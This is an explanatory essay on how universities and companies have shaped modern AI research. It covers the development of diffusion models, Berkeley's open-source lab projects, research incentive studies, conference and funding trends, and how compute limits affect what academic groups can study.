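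The number a runs from 1 (no noise) to 0 (only noise). If the original value is 0.8, a is 0.25 and the noise is −0.5, the noisy value is about −0.03. If a network predicts the noise correctly, the original 0.8 can be calculated from the noisy value. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and the network removes a little at a time. This takes many small steps because a very noisy image could have come from thousands of different pictures.

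Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, Niru Maheswaranathan and Surya Ganguli of Stanford and Eric Weiss of Berkeley published the idea behind diffusion models in March 2015. They used mathematics from physics that describes how a drop of ink spreads through water. Their funders included Khan Academy, an education nonprofit, and the US Office of Naval Research. For the next four years, most researchers worked on a rival method from Montréal that trains two networks against each other and made better pictures at the time.

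In 2019 Yang Song and Stefano Ermon at Stanford arrived at a method very similar to diffusion by a different route. In June 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley went back to the 2015 mathematics of diffusion, simplified the training and produced pictures that rivalled those from generative adversarial networks (GANs). In 2021 OpenAI's diffusion models improved on the best GAN results.

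In December 2021 Robin Rombach and colleagues at LMU Munich greatly reduced the computation diffusion requires by compressing each picture first. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, but the network in the version that became Stable Diffusion processes 16,384, or 48 times fewer. OpenAI released DALL·E 2 in April 2022, and Midjourney opened to the public that July. Stable Diffusion came out in August, after the startup Stability AI supplied the Munich group with computing power.

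The first product came seven years after the first paper, but it is harder to establish how far ahead the researchers were looking. The 2015 paper presents a general way of learning the statistics of a dataset, and nothing in it suggests that they were waiting for an image generator. No one needed a seven-year grant, because several groups each did a project of a year or two and published it. The idea survived because a few people at Stanford and Berkeley were free to work on something unfashionable.

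It might also have arrived without the 2015 paper, since Song and Ermon's route did not depend on that paper. The Berkeley group built on it directly, so the paper probably made the products arrive sooner, but nobody can say by how much.

Most of these people later went to companies. Ho co-founded the image company Ideogram, and Rombach co-founded Black Forest Labs, which investors valued at $3.25 billion in December 2025. Sohl-Dickstein was at Anthropic by August 2025. That month, in the MIT talk *Advice for a (young) investigator* (2025), he urged young scientists to choose research projects on the assumption that AI will soon transform the world. Diffusion has also spread to text. The K2-Horizon team adds a diffusion component to its language models. The component writes several tokens at once for the main model to check, which makes the models up to 2.2 times faster.

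### Software and students from Berkeley

Companies can use open software as soon as they download it, without first having to build it from an idea in a paper. Berkeley has been unusually good at producing such software. Each of its computing labs brings together professors from different specialties and their students for about five years, with money from government and companies, and then closes. The AMPLab opened in 2011, the RISELab replaced it in 2017, and the Sky Computing Lab came next.

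Matei Zaharia, a Berkeley student, began Spark in 2009, shortly before the AMPLab opened. Google had published a method for processing data on thousands of machines, and engineers at Yahoo and elsewhere had built a free version. That version wrote its results to disk after every step, which made it slow for machine learning programs that may go over the same data a hundred times. Spark keeps the data in memory between passes. Zaharia and six others from Berkeley founded Databricks to sell services based on it.

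| Software | What it does | Work began | Company | Last known valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spark | Processes large datasets on many machines | 2009 | Databricks, 2013 | $134 billion, December 2025 |
| Ray | Spreads a program, such as a training run, over many machines | 2016 | Anyscale, 2019 | $1 billion, December 2021 |
| vLLM | Runs a language model for many users at once | 2023 | Inferact, 2026 | $800 million, January 2026 |
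| Chatbot Arena | Ranks models by the public's votes | 2023 | Arena, 2025 | $1.7 billion, January 2026 |

The same professor, Ion Stoica, co-founded Databricks, Anyscale and Arena with students and colleagues. OpenAI used Ray in training the models behind ChatGPT.

vLLM shows how quickly a student project can now spread. While a language model writes, it stores notes on every earlier token. Older programs reserved enough memory for the longest possible reply, so the Berkeley students found that only 20% to 38% of the reserved memory held anything useful. They divided the memory into small blocks and assigned them as needed, as operating systems have done since the 1960s, and one machine could then serve two to four times as many requests. Moonshot now recommends vLLM for running Kimi K3, along with SGLang, another program that Berkeley students helped start, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference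 Dashboard*.

Chatbot Arena shows people two anonymous answers and asks which is better, then ranks the models with Bradley and Terry's formula. Arena is now a company and sells evaluation services to developers whose models it ranks, a conflict of interest it did not have as a university project.

These projects became companies two to four years after the work began, so the labs' five-year horizon was longer than most of the projects inside them. Ruff, who chairs the board of the Linux Foundation, argues that open software needs researchers who stay at a university long enough to publish it and hand it to a neutral foundation before commercial pressure takes over. vLLM fits this pattern, because it joined the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in 2025, before the company was founded. Ray joined the same year, but that was six years after its founders started Anyscale, so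 the order may matter less than Ruff suggests.

### What universities took from companies

Academics rely on companies' ideas as much as companies rely on theirs. Since 2017, a large share of university research on language has used or studied the transformer. Companies also discovered the scaling laws, formulas that predict how well a model will perform based on its size and the data and computing used to train it. Researchers at Baidu described such patterns in 2017, and OpenAI published the best-known version in 2020.

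Under OpenAI's formula, a developer should spend most of any extra computing on a bigger model. With 100 times as much computing, the developer would make the model about 29 times larger and use 3.5 times as much data. In 2022 DeepMind found that the model and the data should both grow about tenfold. Companies had paid for these expensive experiments, but universities did some of the later work that explained why the results differed. Gundlach and colleagues summarise that later work, which traced OpenAI's error to small test models, a miscount of the weights and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

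Pretrained models also passed from companies to universities. Google released BERT in 2018, and Meta released Llama to researchers in 2023. Within weeks of Llama's release, groups at Stanford and Berkeley had adapted it into chatbots, and the Berkeley group started Chatbot Arena partly to compare its chatbot with others. Scientists in many fields now use pretrained models, but *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), a study of half a million papers, concludes that they are not keeping up with the newest models.

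Even K2-Horizon relied on companies' work. Its team copied the dimensions of three of its models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and used a version of DeepSeek-V4 to generate some of the training examples. *Complex KDA* (2026), which analyses the attention method that Moonshot developed for its Kimi models, used European public funding and public supercomputers in Italy, Germany, Portugal and Spain. One of its researchers, Frank Hutter of Freiburg, co-invented AdamW, which engineers at both Moonshot and DeepSeek have used.

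### Whose idea was it?

According to the introduction of *The Complementary Contributions of Academia and Industry to AI Research*, most ideas historically came from universities, while companies seem to have produced more of the recent breakthroughs. But sorting papers by employer gives very different answers depending on the rule for papers that belong to both.

In the table of nine components, four papers have only university and nonprofit authors: attention, AdamW, FlashAttention and DPO. One, on human feedback, has only company authors. The other four are mixed. Aidan Gomez, a co-author of the transformer paper, was a University of Toronto student interning at Google. The 2017 mixture-of-experts paper includes a student from Kraków, and the blog post on Muon has authors from MIT and a startup. Eight of the nine are academic if one university author is enough to make a paper academic,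 and five are industrial if one company author is enough to make it industrial.

Interns account for much of the overlap. Zhihong Shao, the first author of the GRPO paper, was a Tsinghua University student interning at DeepSeek. Yuxian Gu, also a Tsinghua student, worked on a way of training one model to imitate another during an internship at Microsoft. DeepSeek's researchers credit the resulting paper for the step that combines their specialist models into one. *DeepSeek-V4* lists both Shao and Gu as authors.

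Professors with two jobs make the question even harder. Jared Kaplan was a physics professor at Johns Hopkins University and a consultant to OpenAI when OpenAI published its scaling laws, and the paper lists both affiliations. Kaplan had learned physics outside OpenAI, and Johns Hopkins had not trained any large models. Splitting the credit equally between the two institutions would not show a funder what would have happened without one of them.

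## What makes university researchers take long bets

Research on diffusion models continued while it was unfashionable because a few people at Stanford and Berkeley could choose their own problems. Most professors formally have that freedom, but whether they use it for slow, risky work depends partly on what happens to them if the work fails.

### Why punishing early failure discourages new methods

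*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models how an employer should pay someone it wants to try new methods. In each of two periods, a worker can use a conventional method with a known success rate, try a new method with an unknown one, or do very little. The new method is initially expected to succeed less often, but a single success raises its expected success rate above that of the conventional method.

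Suppose the conventional method works half the time. The new method is equally likely to be useless or to work 80% of the time, so a first attempt succeeds 40% of the time. Over two periods, someone who sticks to the conventional method expects one success. Someone who tries the new method, and goes back to the old one after a failure, expects only slightly more, 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.02. Over five periods, the experimenter expects 2.88 successes and the conventional worker 2.5, because there is more time to use a good method after finding it.

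Now suppose the employer dismisses anyone who fails in the first of the two periods. The conventional worker expects 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 successes, and the experimenter expects 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.72. The methods are as good as before, but a worker who wants the most successes should now avoid the new one.

Manso's best contract for encouraging experiments pays nothing for an early success, because the conventional method is more likely to produce one. It pays a lot for two successes in a row, which in his example happen 32% of the time with the new method and 25% with the conventional one. It also pays for a success that follows a failure, so that people keep working after a bad start. Someone who fails and then succeeds therefore earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. When a new method is very unlikely to succeed, an early failure can be the best sign that the worker tried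 it, and the employer may do best to pay for the failure.

The employer also has to commit in advance. In the model, a series of short contracts is enough for conventional work, but it makes it more expensive, and sometimes impossible, to encourage experiments. Prompt feedback also helps because people can drop a bad idea sooner.

The threat of dismissal is useful even here, since it discourages people from doing nothing. Which effect is stronger depends on how much more effort the new method takes. The model also assumes that the employer can't see which method the worker uses. A funding agency can read the proposal, so it could choose risky projects if its reviewers were willing.

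In *Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2011) tested the theory with a computer game in which volunteers ran a lemonade stand for 20 rounds. Players could copy a previous manager's strategy or experiment with other locations and recipes. Some earned a fixed wage, some earned half of all their profits, and some earned half of their profits from the last ten rounds only. According to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*, 80% of the players with the delayed reward ended up at the best location, compared with 60% of those on the fixed wage and 40% of those who earned a share throughout. Players risked very little by experimenting, so the results are better evidence for the logic of the theory than for how scientists behave when their livelihoods are at stake.

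### Howard Hughes investigators and federal grantees

In 1980 Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to support three projects. Reviewers liked two of them. They thought the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail, and advised him to drop it. He put nearly all the money into it anyway, and it led to the knock-out mice that many biologists later used, and to a Nobel Prize in 2007. When the grant came up for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." Without good results by then, he would probably have lost the funding.

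*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares NIH grants with funding from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a nonprofit that funds biologists at universities. At the time of the study, a standard NIH grant lasted three to five years, paid for a specific project, and was hard to renew without results. Hughes typically appointed scientists for five years, let them change direction whenever they liked, and usually renewed the appointment at least once. For renewal, scientists submitted only their five best papers, though they typically published about 25 during the term. Those who lost their appointment got two more years of money to wind down.

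Hughes was also more lenient at first, ending 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28.3% of those remaining at the second. A scientist's papers helped predict the second decision but not the first, broadly in line with Manso's theory.

The study followed 73 scientists whom Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995. Because they were already outstanding, it compared them with 393 biologists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and then relied mostly on NIH grants. It gave more weight to prize winners who seemed likely to be appointed by Hughes, based on their field, age, gender, funding and highly cited papers. It also compared each person's output before and after the appointment, which removes the effect of fixed differences in talent.

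By this method, a Hughes appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%. It raised the number in the most cited 5% by 55% and nearly doubled the number in the top 1%. The scientists also took up newer topics and moved further from their earlier ones. They had more failures too, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before the appointment.

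The two groups published at about the same rate for roughly three years. The Hughes scientists pulled ahead only after four or five, so an agency that checked after three years would have seen no benefit.

Azoulay and colleagues treat the extra failures as evidence that Hughes did more than pick people who were about to succeed anyway, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Someone who publishes 39% more papers and 35% more failures has about the same proportion of failures as before. This comparison is rough because the two estimates come from slightly different methods. The near-doubling of papers in the top 1% is harder to explain by volume alone.

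The Hughes scientists also had more money. Per dollar, they published no more papers than the NIH-funded scientists, so the study can't separate the effect of patience from the effect of a bigger budget. Matching also accounts only for things the researchers could measure. The study left out four Hughes scientists because their records were so strong that no prize winner resembled them. The appointment panel may also have recognised people who were ready to branch out before their papers showed it. Azoulay and colleagues point out that similar panels had chosen the prize winners, but those panels met years earlier in the scientists' careers, when they had much less evidence to judge.

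It is also unclear whether the scheme would work for ordinary scientists, since Hughes funds only exceptional ones. Most likely, the combination of patience, freedom and generous funding led very good biologists to do more important work. Manso co-wrote all three studies, so independent tests in other fields would be useful.

### Before and after tenure

Tenure is universities' own protection against early failure, and professors often defend it by saying that it frees people to take risks. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) tested this claim on more than 12,000 US professors in 15 disciplines.

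Professors published more and more in the years before tenure, and their output peaked just before the decision. After it, output stayed high in laboratory subjects such as biology and chemistry but fell substantially in others, such as mathematics and sociology. A probable reason is that the head of a laboratory still has to win grants to pay students and staff, so tenure removes less of the pressure to publish.

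Tripodi and colleagues found that professors produced more novel work after tenure but wrote fewer highly cited papers. Age alone doesn't explain this, because the change followed the tenure decision even among people at the same career age who had received tenure in different years.

Professors take more risks once they have tenure, as its defenders usually argue, but on average they don't produce more hits in the years that follow. The Hughes scientists took more risks and also produced more hits. Under Manso's theory, one possible reason for the difference is that tenure removes the penalty for failure without adding much reward for late success. Hughes also gave its scientists more money, which tenure doesn't do. Some professors may also have saved their strongest work for the years just before the tenure decision.

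Tenure also arrives late. A computer scientist who finishes a PhD at 28 and becomes a professor at 30 will usually be about 36 when the university decides whether to grant it. If the study of 12.5 million researchers is right, people are most likely to do disruptive work in the years before that decision.

### Papers that take years to be noticed

Citations may also undervalue the work professors do after tenure, because unusual papers often take a long time to attract attention. *Bias Against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) examined the research articles from 2001 in a large database covering all the sciences. It identified papers that cited combinations of journals no earlier paper had cited together, and gave higher scores to more distant combinations. About one paper in nine contained a new combination.

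The most novel papers were less likely than others to be among the top 1% by citations in their first few years, but more likely to be there after about 15 years. Their results also varied more, and they tended to appear in less prestigious journals than expected. A hiring committee that counts citations over three years will therefore tend to pass over some of the people whose work will matter most 15 years later.

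These are averages across all of science, from papers published when work spread more slowly. Machine-learning researchers now read new papers within days, and citations come faster. But researchers in a fast-moving field may also give up sooner on an idea that doesn't work immediately. Few researchers built on the 2015 diffusion paper for four years, while the field was growing quickly.

### Three deadlines a year

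The main machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, have deadlines in roughly May, September and January, so a researcher can submit about every four months. NeurIPS published 90 papers in 1987, according to Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*. It received 9,467 submissions in 2020. For 2025, its main track received 21,575 valid submissions and accepted 5,290, or 24.5%, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

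ICLR grew even faster. *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, a post on a computer science forum, reports 19,797 valid submissions for 2026, up from 11,672 a year earlier. ICML received about 12,100 in 2025, up from about 9,500 in 2024. AAAI, a broader AI conference, grew from 9,000 submissions in 2022 to 29,000 for 2026, according to *Dear researchers* (Henley, 2026). Rejected papers usually go to the next conference, so adding these figures would count many papers twice.

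Departments and companies don't publish how many papers a student needs to get a job. Three published papers is a common rule of thumb for a thesis, and the strongest applicants for professorships have many more. A single accepted ICLR paper raised a student's chance of joining a big technology firm by 9.4 percentage points.

A student can estimate the risk of a long bet. Suppose a paper has a 25% chance of acceptance at each conference and the student can submit it to three conferences a year. The chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. A student who spends four years on four separate one-year projects can expect 2.3 accepted papers and has only a 3% chance of having none. A student who spends those four years on one project with a 30% chance of working has a 70% chance of finishing with little to show for it. The long project might be worth far more to everyone else if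 it worked, but the student would bear most of the loss if it failed. In practice students split a long project into publishable parts, which reduces the risk but also favours projects that are easy to divide.

Hiring committees could change this without any new money. In 2015 the Computing Research Association recommended that they read a candidate's few best papers instead of counting them all, which is close to what Hughes does at renewal. But a committee that can count the papers of 400 applicants in an afternoon doesn't have time to read even three by each of them.

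Journals accept submissions all year, so researchers can avoid conference deadlines by publishing in them. One journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, asks reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would care, and doesn't require a big advance. NeurIPS (2026) now lets researchers present papers from three journals at the conference, to bring the papers more attention. It chose 88 for 2026, fewer than one for every 60 papers in the previous year's main track.

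Workshops, the small meetings that run alongside the conference, are more open to half-finished ideas. NeurIPS accepted 102 of 477 workshop proposals for 2026 and tried to balance research areas, applications and theory (NeurIPS, 2026). But a workshop paper seldom counts for much in a job application.

### Crowding into AI

Henley, who teaches at Carnegie Mellon, blames incentives for so many software engineering researchers switching to AI. Funding agencies ask for AI proposals, conferences add AI topics, and universities advertise for AI professors. Henley's AI papers get cited far more often than the rest. At the main software engineering conference in 2025, a third of the research papers involved AI. Henley fears that people are neglecting other problems, such as the cloud computing failures that repeatedly took banks, airlines and shops offline that year.

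There is a precedent in medicine. In the early twentieth century many researchers studied bacteriophages, viruses that kill particular bacteria, as a treatment for infections. Most of them moved to antibiotics after the discovery of penicillin in 1928, and by the 1950s they had largely abandoned bacteriophages. Interest returned in the 2000s as bacteria became resistant to antibiotics. Moving to antibiotics saved an enormous number of lives, but it may have been a mistake for so few researchers to keep studying bacteriophages.

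*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) measured the crowding across 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. AI's share of the papers rose from 40% in 2017 to more than 55% in 2025. The study also measured how unevenly papers used keywords, on a scale from 0 (every keyword appears equally often) to 1 (a single keyword accounts for everything). This measure had barely changed for decades, but it rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after the transformer appeared.

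To find people who had changed subject, they then labelled each researcher in each year as working on AI, computer systems or theory, according to where most of that year's papers fell. They found 918,862 changes of label, of which 53.8% were moves into AI. The people most likely to move were in mid-career and had published more than about 80% of their colleagues had.

The 53.8% figure is less dramatic than it sounds. Someone who works on both AI and systems may be classified differently every year without changing interests, and each round trip adds one move into AI and one out of it. With only three subjects, such people alone would put the figure near 50%. More reliable evidence is that more researchers moved into AI than out of it in every year of the study.

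Reviewers' average confidence in their own reviews also fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025, at 45 conferences and other venues inside and outside AI. Lu and colleagues think this is because reviewers increasingly receive papers outside their expertise. This probably hurts unusual papers most, since a reviewer who doesn't understand the subject has little reason to take a chance on the paper.

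The study's largest claim is that new ideas run out faster after each breakthrough than after the last. It treats every noun that appears in at least ten papers for two years running as an idea, and counts how many are in use. The number rose after the AlexNet and transformer breakthroughs and later fell, more steeply the second time. It seems to be falling again after the arrival of large language models, but the researchers admit that the period since 2022 is too short to be sure. Nouns are also a poor measure of ideas. For example, "attention" was an ordinary English word long before 2014, so a new use of it wouldn't count as a new idea. The trend also conflicts with Tang and colleagues' finding that AI papers became more disruptive after 2014.

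To cope with the number of submissions, several conferences now require people who submit more papers to review more, which may make matters worse. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 scientists, five of whom wrote about ten times as many papers as the others. When reviewing duties rose with submissions, those five did a growing share of the reviewing, and the accepted papers clustered around their tastes. The simulation assumes that reviewers favour work like their own, so it only shows how the problem could arise.

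Lu and colleagues accept that concentrating on a successful method can be efficient, but they want institutions to protect some variety because nobody can predict where the next breakthrough will come from. Arrow gives a similar reason for starting many lines of research at once. Lu and colleagues can't tell from their data how much variety is enough.

### Federal money in 2025 and 2026

American professors get more than half of their research money from the federal government, so its budget limits how much long-term research universities can do. For fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, the White House asked Congress to reduce the National Science Foundation's (NSF) budget from about $9.06 billion to $3.9 billion, a 57% cut. NSF's computing directorate would have lost nearly two-thirds of its money, while spending on AI would have stayed about level. The White House also asked to cut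 the National Institutes of Health by roughly 40%, to about $27.5 billion.

Congress rejected most of this and kept the 2026 totals fairly close to normal. The appropriations act that became law in January 2026 gave NSF $8.75 billion, 3.4% less than the year before. The act covering NIH followed in February and gave it about $48.7 billion, slightly more than in 2025.

Individual grants became less certain than the totals suggest. In the spring of 2025, NSF cancelled more than 1,500 grants partway through, mostly saying that they no longer fitted its priorities. Courts later ordered the government to restore some of them. In Manso's terms, the agency broke its commitment. A researcher who has seen a colleague lose a five-year grant after two years has reason to choose a project that will produce results within two years.

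A change in how agencies pay for grants had mixed effects. Agencies have usually paid for many grants one year at a time. In the summer of 2025, the White House's budget office told NIH to pay the full cost of many new grants at the start. Suppose an agency spends $10 million a year on 50 five-year grants of $200,000 a year each, with ten grants ending and ten beginning every year. If it starts paying for all five years at once, each new grant costs $1 million. The ten grants that end free only $2 million, so the agency can make two new awards instead of ten. The number rises by two each year and returns to ten in the fifth year.

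The security of such a grant encourages researchers to take long bets. Those who apply in the first few years are much less likely to win one, and people starting their first laboratories are the least able to wait. Reviewers who can fund only a few proposals also tend to choose the safest ones.

### Institutions with longer terms

Several new organisations try to offer longer or more flexible terms than ordinary grants. None has had an evaluation like the Hughes study, with a comparison group.

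| Institution | Money | Length of commitment | Measured effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused research organisations (United States, from 2021) | Usually $20 million to $100 million each | About five to seven years | None |
| Arc Institute (California, 2021) | At least $650 million pledged at its founding | Eight years per lead scientist, renewable | None |
| ARIA (Britain, 2023) | £800 million at first, then at least £1 billion for 2026 to 2030 | Three to five years per programme director; ten years of protection for the agency | None |
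| Laude Institute (United States, 2025) | $100 million pledged by its founder | Five years for its largest grant | None |

A focused research organisation (FRO) is a temporary nonprofit with one technical goal, such as building a tool or dataset that other scientists need. It employs a full-time team of perhaps 10 to 30 people and plans to close or become something else when the work is done. Convergent Research, founded in 2021, sets up most of them. The one closest to AI is the Lean FRO, which began in 2023 with money from the Simons and Sloan foundations and other donors. It maintains Lean, a programming language in which people can write mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

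Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. By 2024, Google DeepMind was using it to train a system that solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Maintaining a language produces few papers and little revenue, so neither a university department nor a company had a strong reason to pay for it. Lean's widespread use is an achievement, but much of it came before Lean had its own focused research organisation. That format also suits only projects whose goal someone can describe at the start, which rules out much of the most uncertain research.

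The Arc Institute is closer to the Hughes model. Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, started it with the biologists Silvana Konermann and Patrick Hsu, and it works with Stanford, Berkeley and the University of California, San Francisco. Its lead scientists get eight years of funding to spend on whatever they choose, so they don't need to apply for grants. In February 2025 Arc and its partners, including Nvidia, released Evo 2, a model trained on the DNA of more than 100,000 species. The institute was just over three years old at the time, so Evo 2 is better evidence that Arc can assemble money, computers and specialists quickly than that its eight-year terms change what scientists attempt.

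The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has the most explicit policy on failure. A section on "tolerance to failure" in the 2022 Act that created it allows the agency to give particular weight to research with a high risk of failure. The Act also stops ministers from closing the agency for its first ten years, which is a stronger commitment than most public funders can make. Programme directors choose a problem and fund universities, companies and others to work on it. One programme is spending £42 million to find much cheaper hardware for AI, and another is spending £59 million on mathematical guarantees that AI systems will behave safely. The directors serve only a few years, so they have a shorter time horizon than the agency does.

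Andy Konwinski, who co-founded Databricks after working in Berkeley's AMPLab, set up the Laude Institute in 2025 to support computer scientists. It makes small, fast grants to help researchers finish and release projects, and large ones for longer work. The largest so far gives $3 million a year for five years to a new AI systems lab at Berkeley, led by Ion Stoica and due to open in 2027. The grant's length fits Berkeley's habit of running labs for about five years. The $15 million total is about 1.5% of what World Labs raised in its February 2026 round, but it is spread over a longer period than most funding rounds last.

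## What universities can study without a frontier lab's computers

If a top graphics chip rented for $2 an hour, the Laude Institute's $3 million a year would buy the new Berkeley lab about 1.5 million chip-hours, with nothing left for salaries. According to NVIDIA, OpenAI used more than 2.1 million hours on H100 chips to train gpt-oss-120b, a model it released for anyone to download in August 2025. Most university groups have far less money than the Berkeley lab, so the cost of computing rules out some research questions for them.

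### What a university group has

Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024 for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). The typical researcher could use four graphics chips for a few days at a time. Better-equipped researchers could use four for weeks, or eight to sixteen for days. Only one in ten had any H100s, then the newest chip in common use.

Some 85% of respondents had no budget for renting computers online. Renting costs more in the long run, since a machine with eight of Nvidia's older A100 chips cost less than $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. But university machines have queues, which one respondent said could last up to two or three days and another said got much longer before conference deadlines. And 41% worked on clusters that couldn't link several machines for one job, which limits the size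 of model they can train.

An earlier survey, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), covered language researchers in both universities and companies. Of the 229 respondents who reported their chip counts, 62% had fewer than eight, and 15 had access to 86% of the total. Both surveys relied on volunteers, and universities have bought newer chips since, so the figures give only a rough idea of the gap today.

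Khandelwal and colleagues also timed a few training steps of several models on different chips to work out how long a full run would take. The Pythia models in the table are small language models that a nonprofit research group released in 2023.

| Model | Weights | Four A100s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 1 billion | 18 days | 4 days |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 170 days | 32 days |
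| gpt-oss-20b | about 20 billion | about 16 years | about 3 years |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | about 160 years | about 30 years |

The times for the two OpenAI models come from dividing NVIDIA's total hours by eight, and assume that four A100s are slower than eight H100s by the same factor as for Pythia-6.9B. These times are optimistic, because training the larger model would take about three times the memory of eight H100s, and NVIDIA's total probably leaves out the experiments that came before the final run.

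OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-5, two days after gpt-oss-120b and did not say how much computing its training took. A university group that wants to study how the strongest models learn therefore can't repeat their training, and usually can't find out what it involved.

### Behaviour that appears only in large models

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google asked language models to write out their reasoning before answering school maths problems. The largest model, with 540 billion weights, improved from 18% correct to 57%. Models with far fewer than 100 billion weights gained little, and some did worse because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense. A group that could run only small models might reasonably have dropped the idea.

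Some sudden improvements come partly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. A larger model that gets each digit right 70% of the time scores 17%, and one at 90% scores 59%. Accuracy on each digit improves steadily, but researchers who mark only whole answers will see almost no improvement at first and then a jump.

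In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo at Stanford studied the sudden jumps in arithmetic ability that seemed to appear as OpenAI's GPT-3 models got larger. When they gave partial credit for answers, the jumps mostly turned into smooth curves. They got the answers by paying for OpenAI's public service, without training a large model of their own. Academics can do a good deal of research this way, but only on what a model writes. They can't examine the inside of a closed model or change how it learned, and the company may withdraw the version they studied.

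Smaller models also gain abilities over time that only larger ones used to have. Developers now teach models with a few billion weights to reason step by step, often by training them on text that larger models wrote. A university group can therefore study reasoning on its own machines, which only the richest companies could do a few years ago.

### Changes to the transformer that did not carry over

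A method that makes up for a shortage of data or training time is less useful to a company that can add more of both. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the OLMo models at the Allen Institute for AI, gives an example in *OLMo 2 1B training lessons*. To improve a model with a billion weights, the team considered older techniques that suit small models but had gone out of favour because they don't scale up.

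Methods can also fail when model size stays the same. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 published changes to the transformer in one program at Google. They applied the changes to a baseline model with 223 million weights, trained each version on the same web text with the same settings, and tested it on language understanding, summarising, answering questions and translation. Most of the changes made no meaningful difference.

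Their results cover 51 variants. Fifteen predicted unseen text better than the original transformer did, and only eight cut the prediction error by more than 1%. Three of the eight were mixture of experts and two related designs. The other five added a "gate" to a small step in each layer. At that step the original transformer turns negative numbers into zero. A gated version calculates two numbers, a and b, and multiplies one by a function of the other. The best-known version, SwiGLU, uses:

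output = a × b / (1 + e^(−b))

If a is 2 and b is 1, the output is about 1.46.

To check whether they had made mistakes, Narang and colleagues wrote to the inventors of 12 of the changes, and the six who replied all confirmed that the new code was right. They also tried 25 times to tune one design that had done badly. Two attempts improved on the first result, but neither matched the original transformer. They concluded that many changes probably help only in the program and on the tasks they were developed for.

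The study may have favored Google's own ideas. Noam Shazeer, who proposed SwiGLU and co-wrote the 2017 paper on mixture of experts, also co-wrote the study, and several of the successful changes came from the program it used. But engineers outside Google have since adopted both SwiGLU and mixture of experts. DeepSeek-V4 uses a mixture of experts, and SwiGLU is standard in models that follow Meta's Llama.

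In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) at Tencent, the Chinese internet company, repeated the exercise with newer ideas. They tested 19 changes in a model with 1.2 billion weights. Six seemed to help, six did harm and seven made no clear difference. When researchers test 19 useless changes at the usual standard of evidence, about one will look useful or harmful by luck. After correcting for this, the team was left with two improvements. One of them failed in a model with 3 billion weights, where training broke down in all three attempts.

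The other, Softpick, makes a small change to the attention calculation by subtracting an equal share from every word's weight and setting anything negative to zero. In the earlier example of translating "the red car", the weights were 4%, 11% and 84%. With three words the equal share is 33%, so only "car" keeps any weight, at 51%. Researchers at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence developed Softpick and tested it on models of up to 340 million weights. It still worked in later tests on models several times larger, though it raised average accuracy only from 48.3% to 49.2%.

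A method can also fail in a small test and still work at large scale. HyperConnections, which adds extra channels between layers, cut accuracy by two points in the Tencent test and broke down at 3 billion weights. DeepSeek still used a version of it in DeepSeek-V4, after adding the 1967 rescaling procedure to keep it stable. The Tencent team did not tune the settings for each method, so its results show which changes work without tuning. A company with time and computers can get more out of some of them.

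Each 1.2-billion-weight run took about 16 hours on one machine with eight chips. All 20 runs, counting the unmodified model, would take about two weeks, so a well-equipped university group could have done this part of the study. This kind of replication suits universities because a company gains little from telling its competitors which published methods don't work.

### Raffel's case for small experiments

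Colin Raffel, who co-wrote the 2021 study at Google and is now a professor at the University of Toronto, often hears from students who have been told that their work won't matter to the big companies. In *Academic Research Does Not Exist To Serve Industry* (2026), posted in August, Raffel responds that usefulness to companies is not the right test of research, and he also defends small experiments on practical grounds.

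Raffel accepts that many methods fail in a new setting and calls this "nothing to be proud of". But most people who build or use models work at a fairly small scale, so a method that reliably helps there helps most of them. A hospital that runs a small model on its own machines, for example, has no reason to care whether a method also helps a model with a trillion weights. Getting the same result for less money is also useful at any scale.

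Raffel also claims that limited resources force people to be creative and sometimes lead to methods that do scale. The training method Muon supports this claim. The contest that led Keller Jordan to develop it used a model of about 124 million weights and eight H100s, a scale that a good university machine can handle, yet Muon later worked in Moonshot's trillion-weight model. The American startup Arcee then used it to train a model with 400 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens, and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports no sudden jumps in error during the run.

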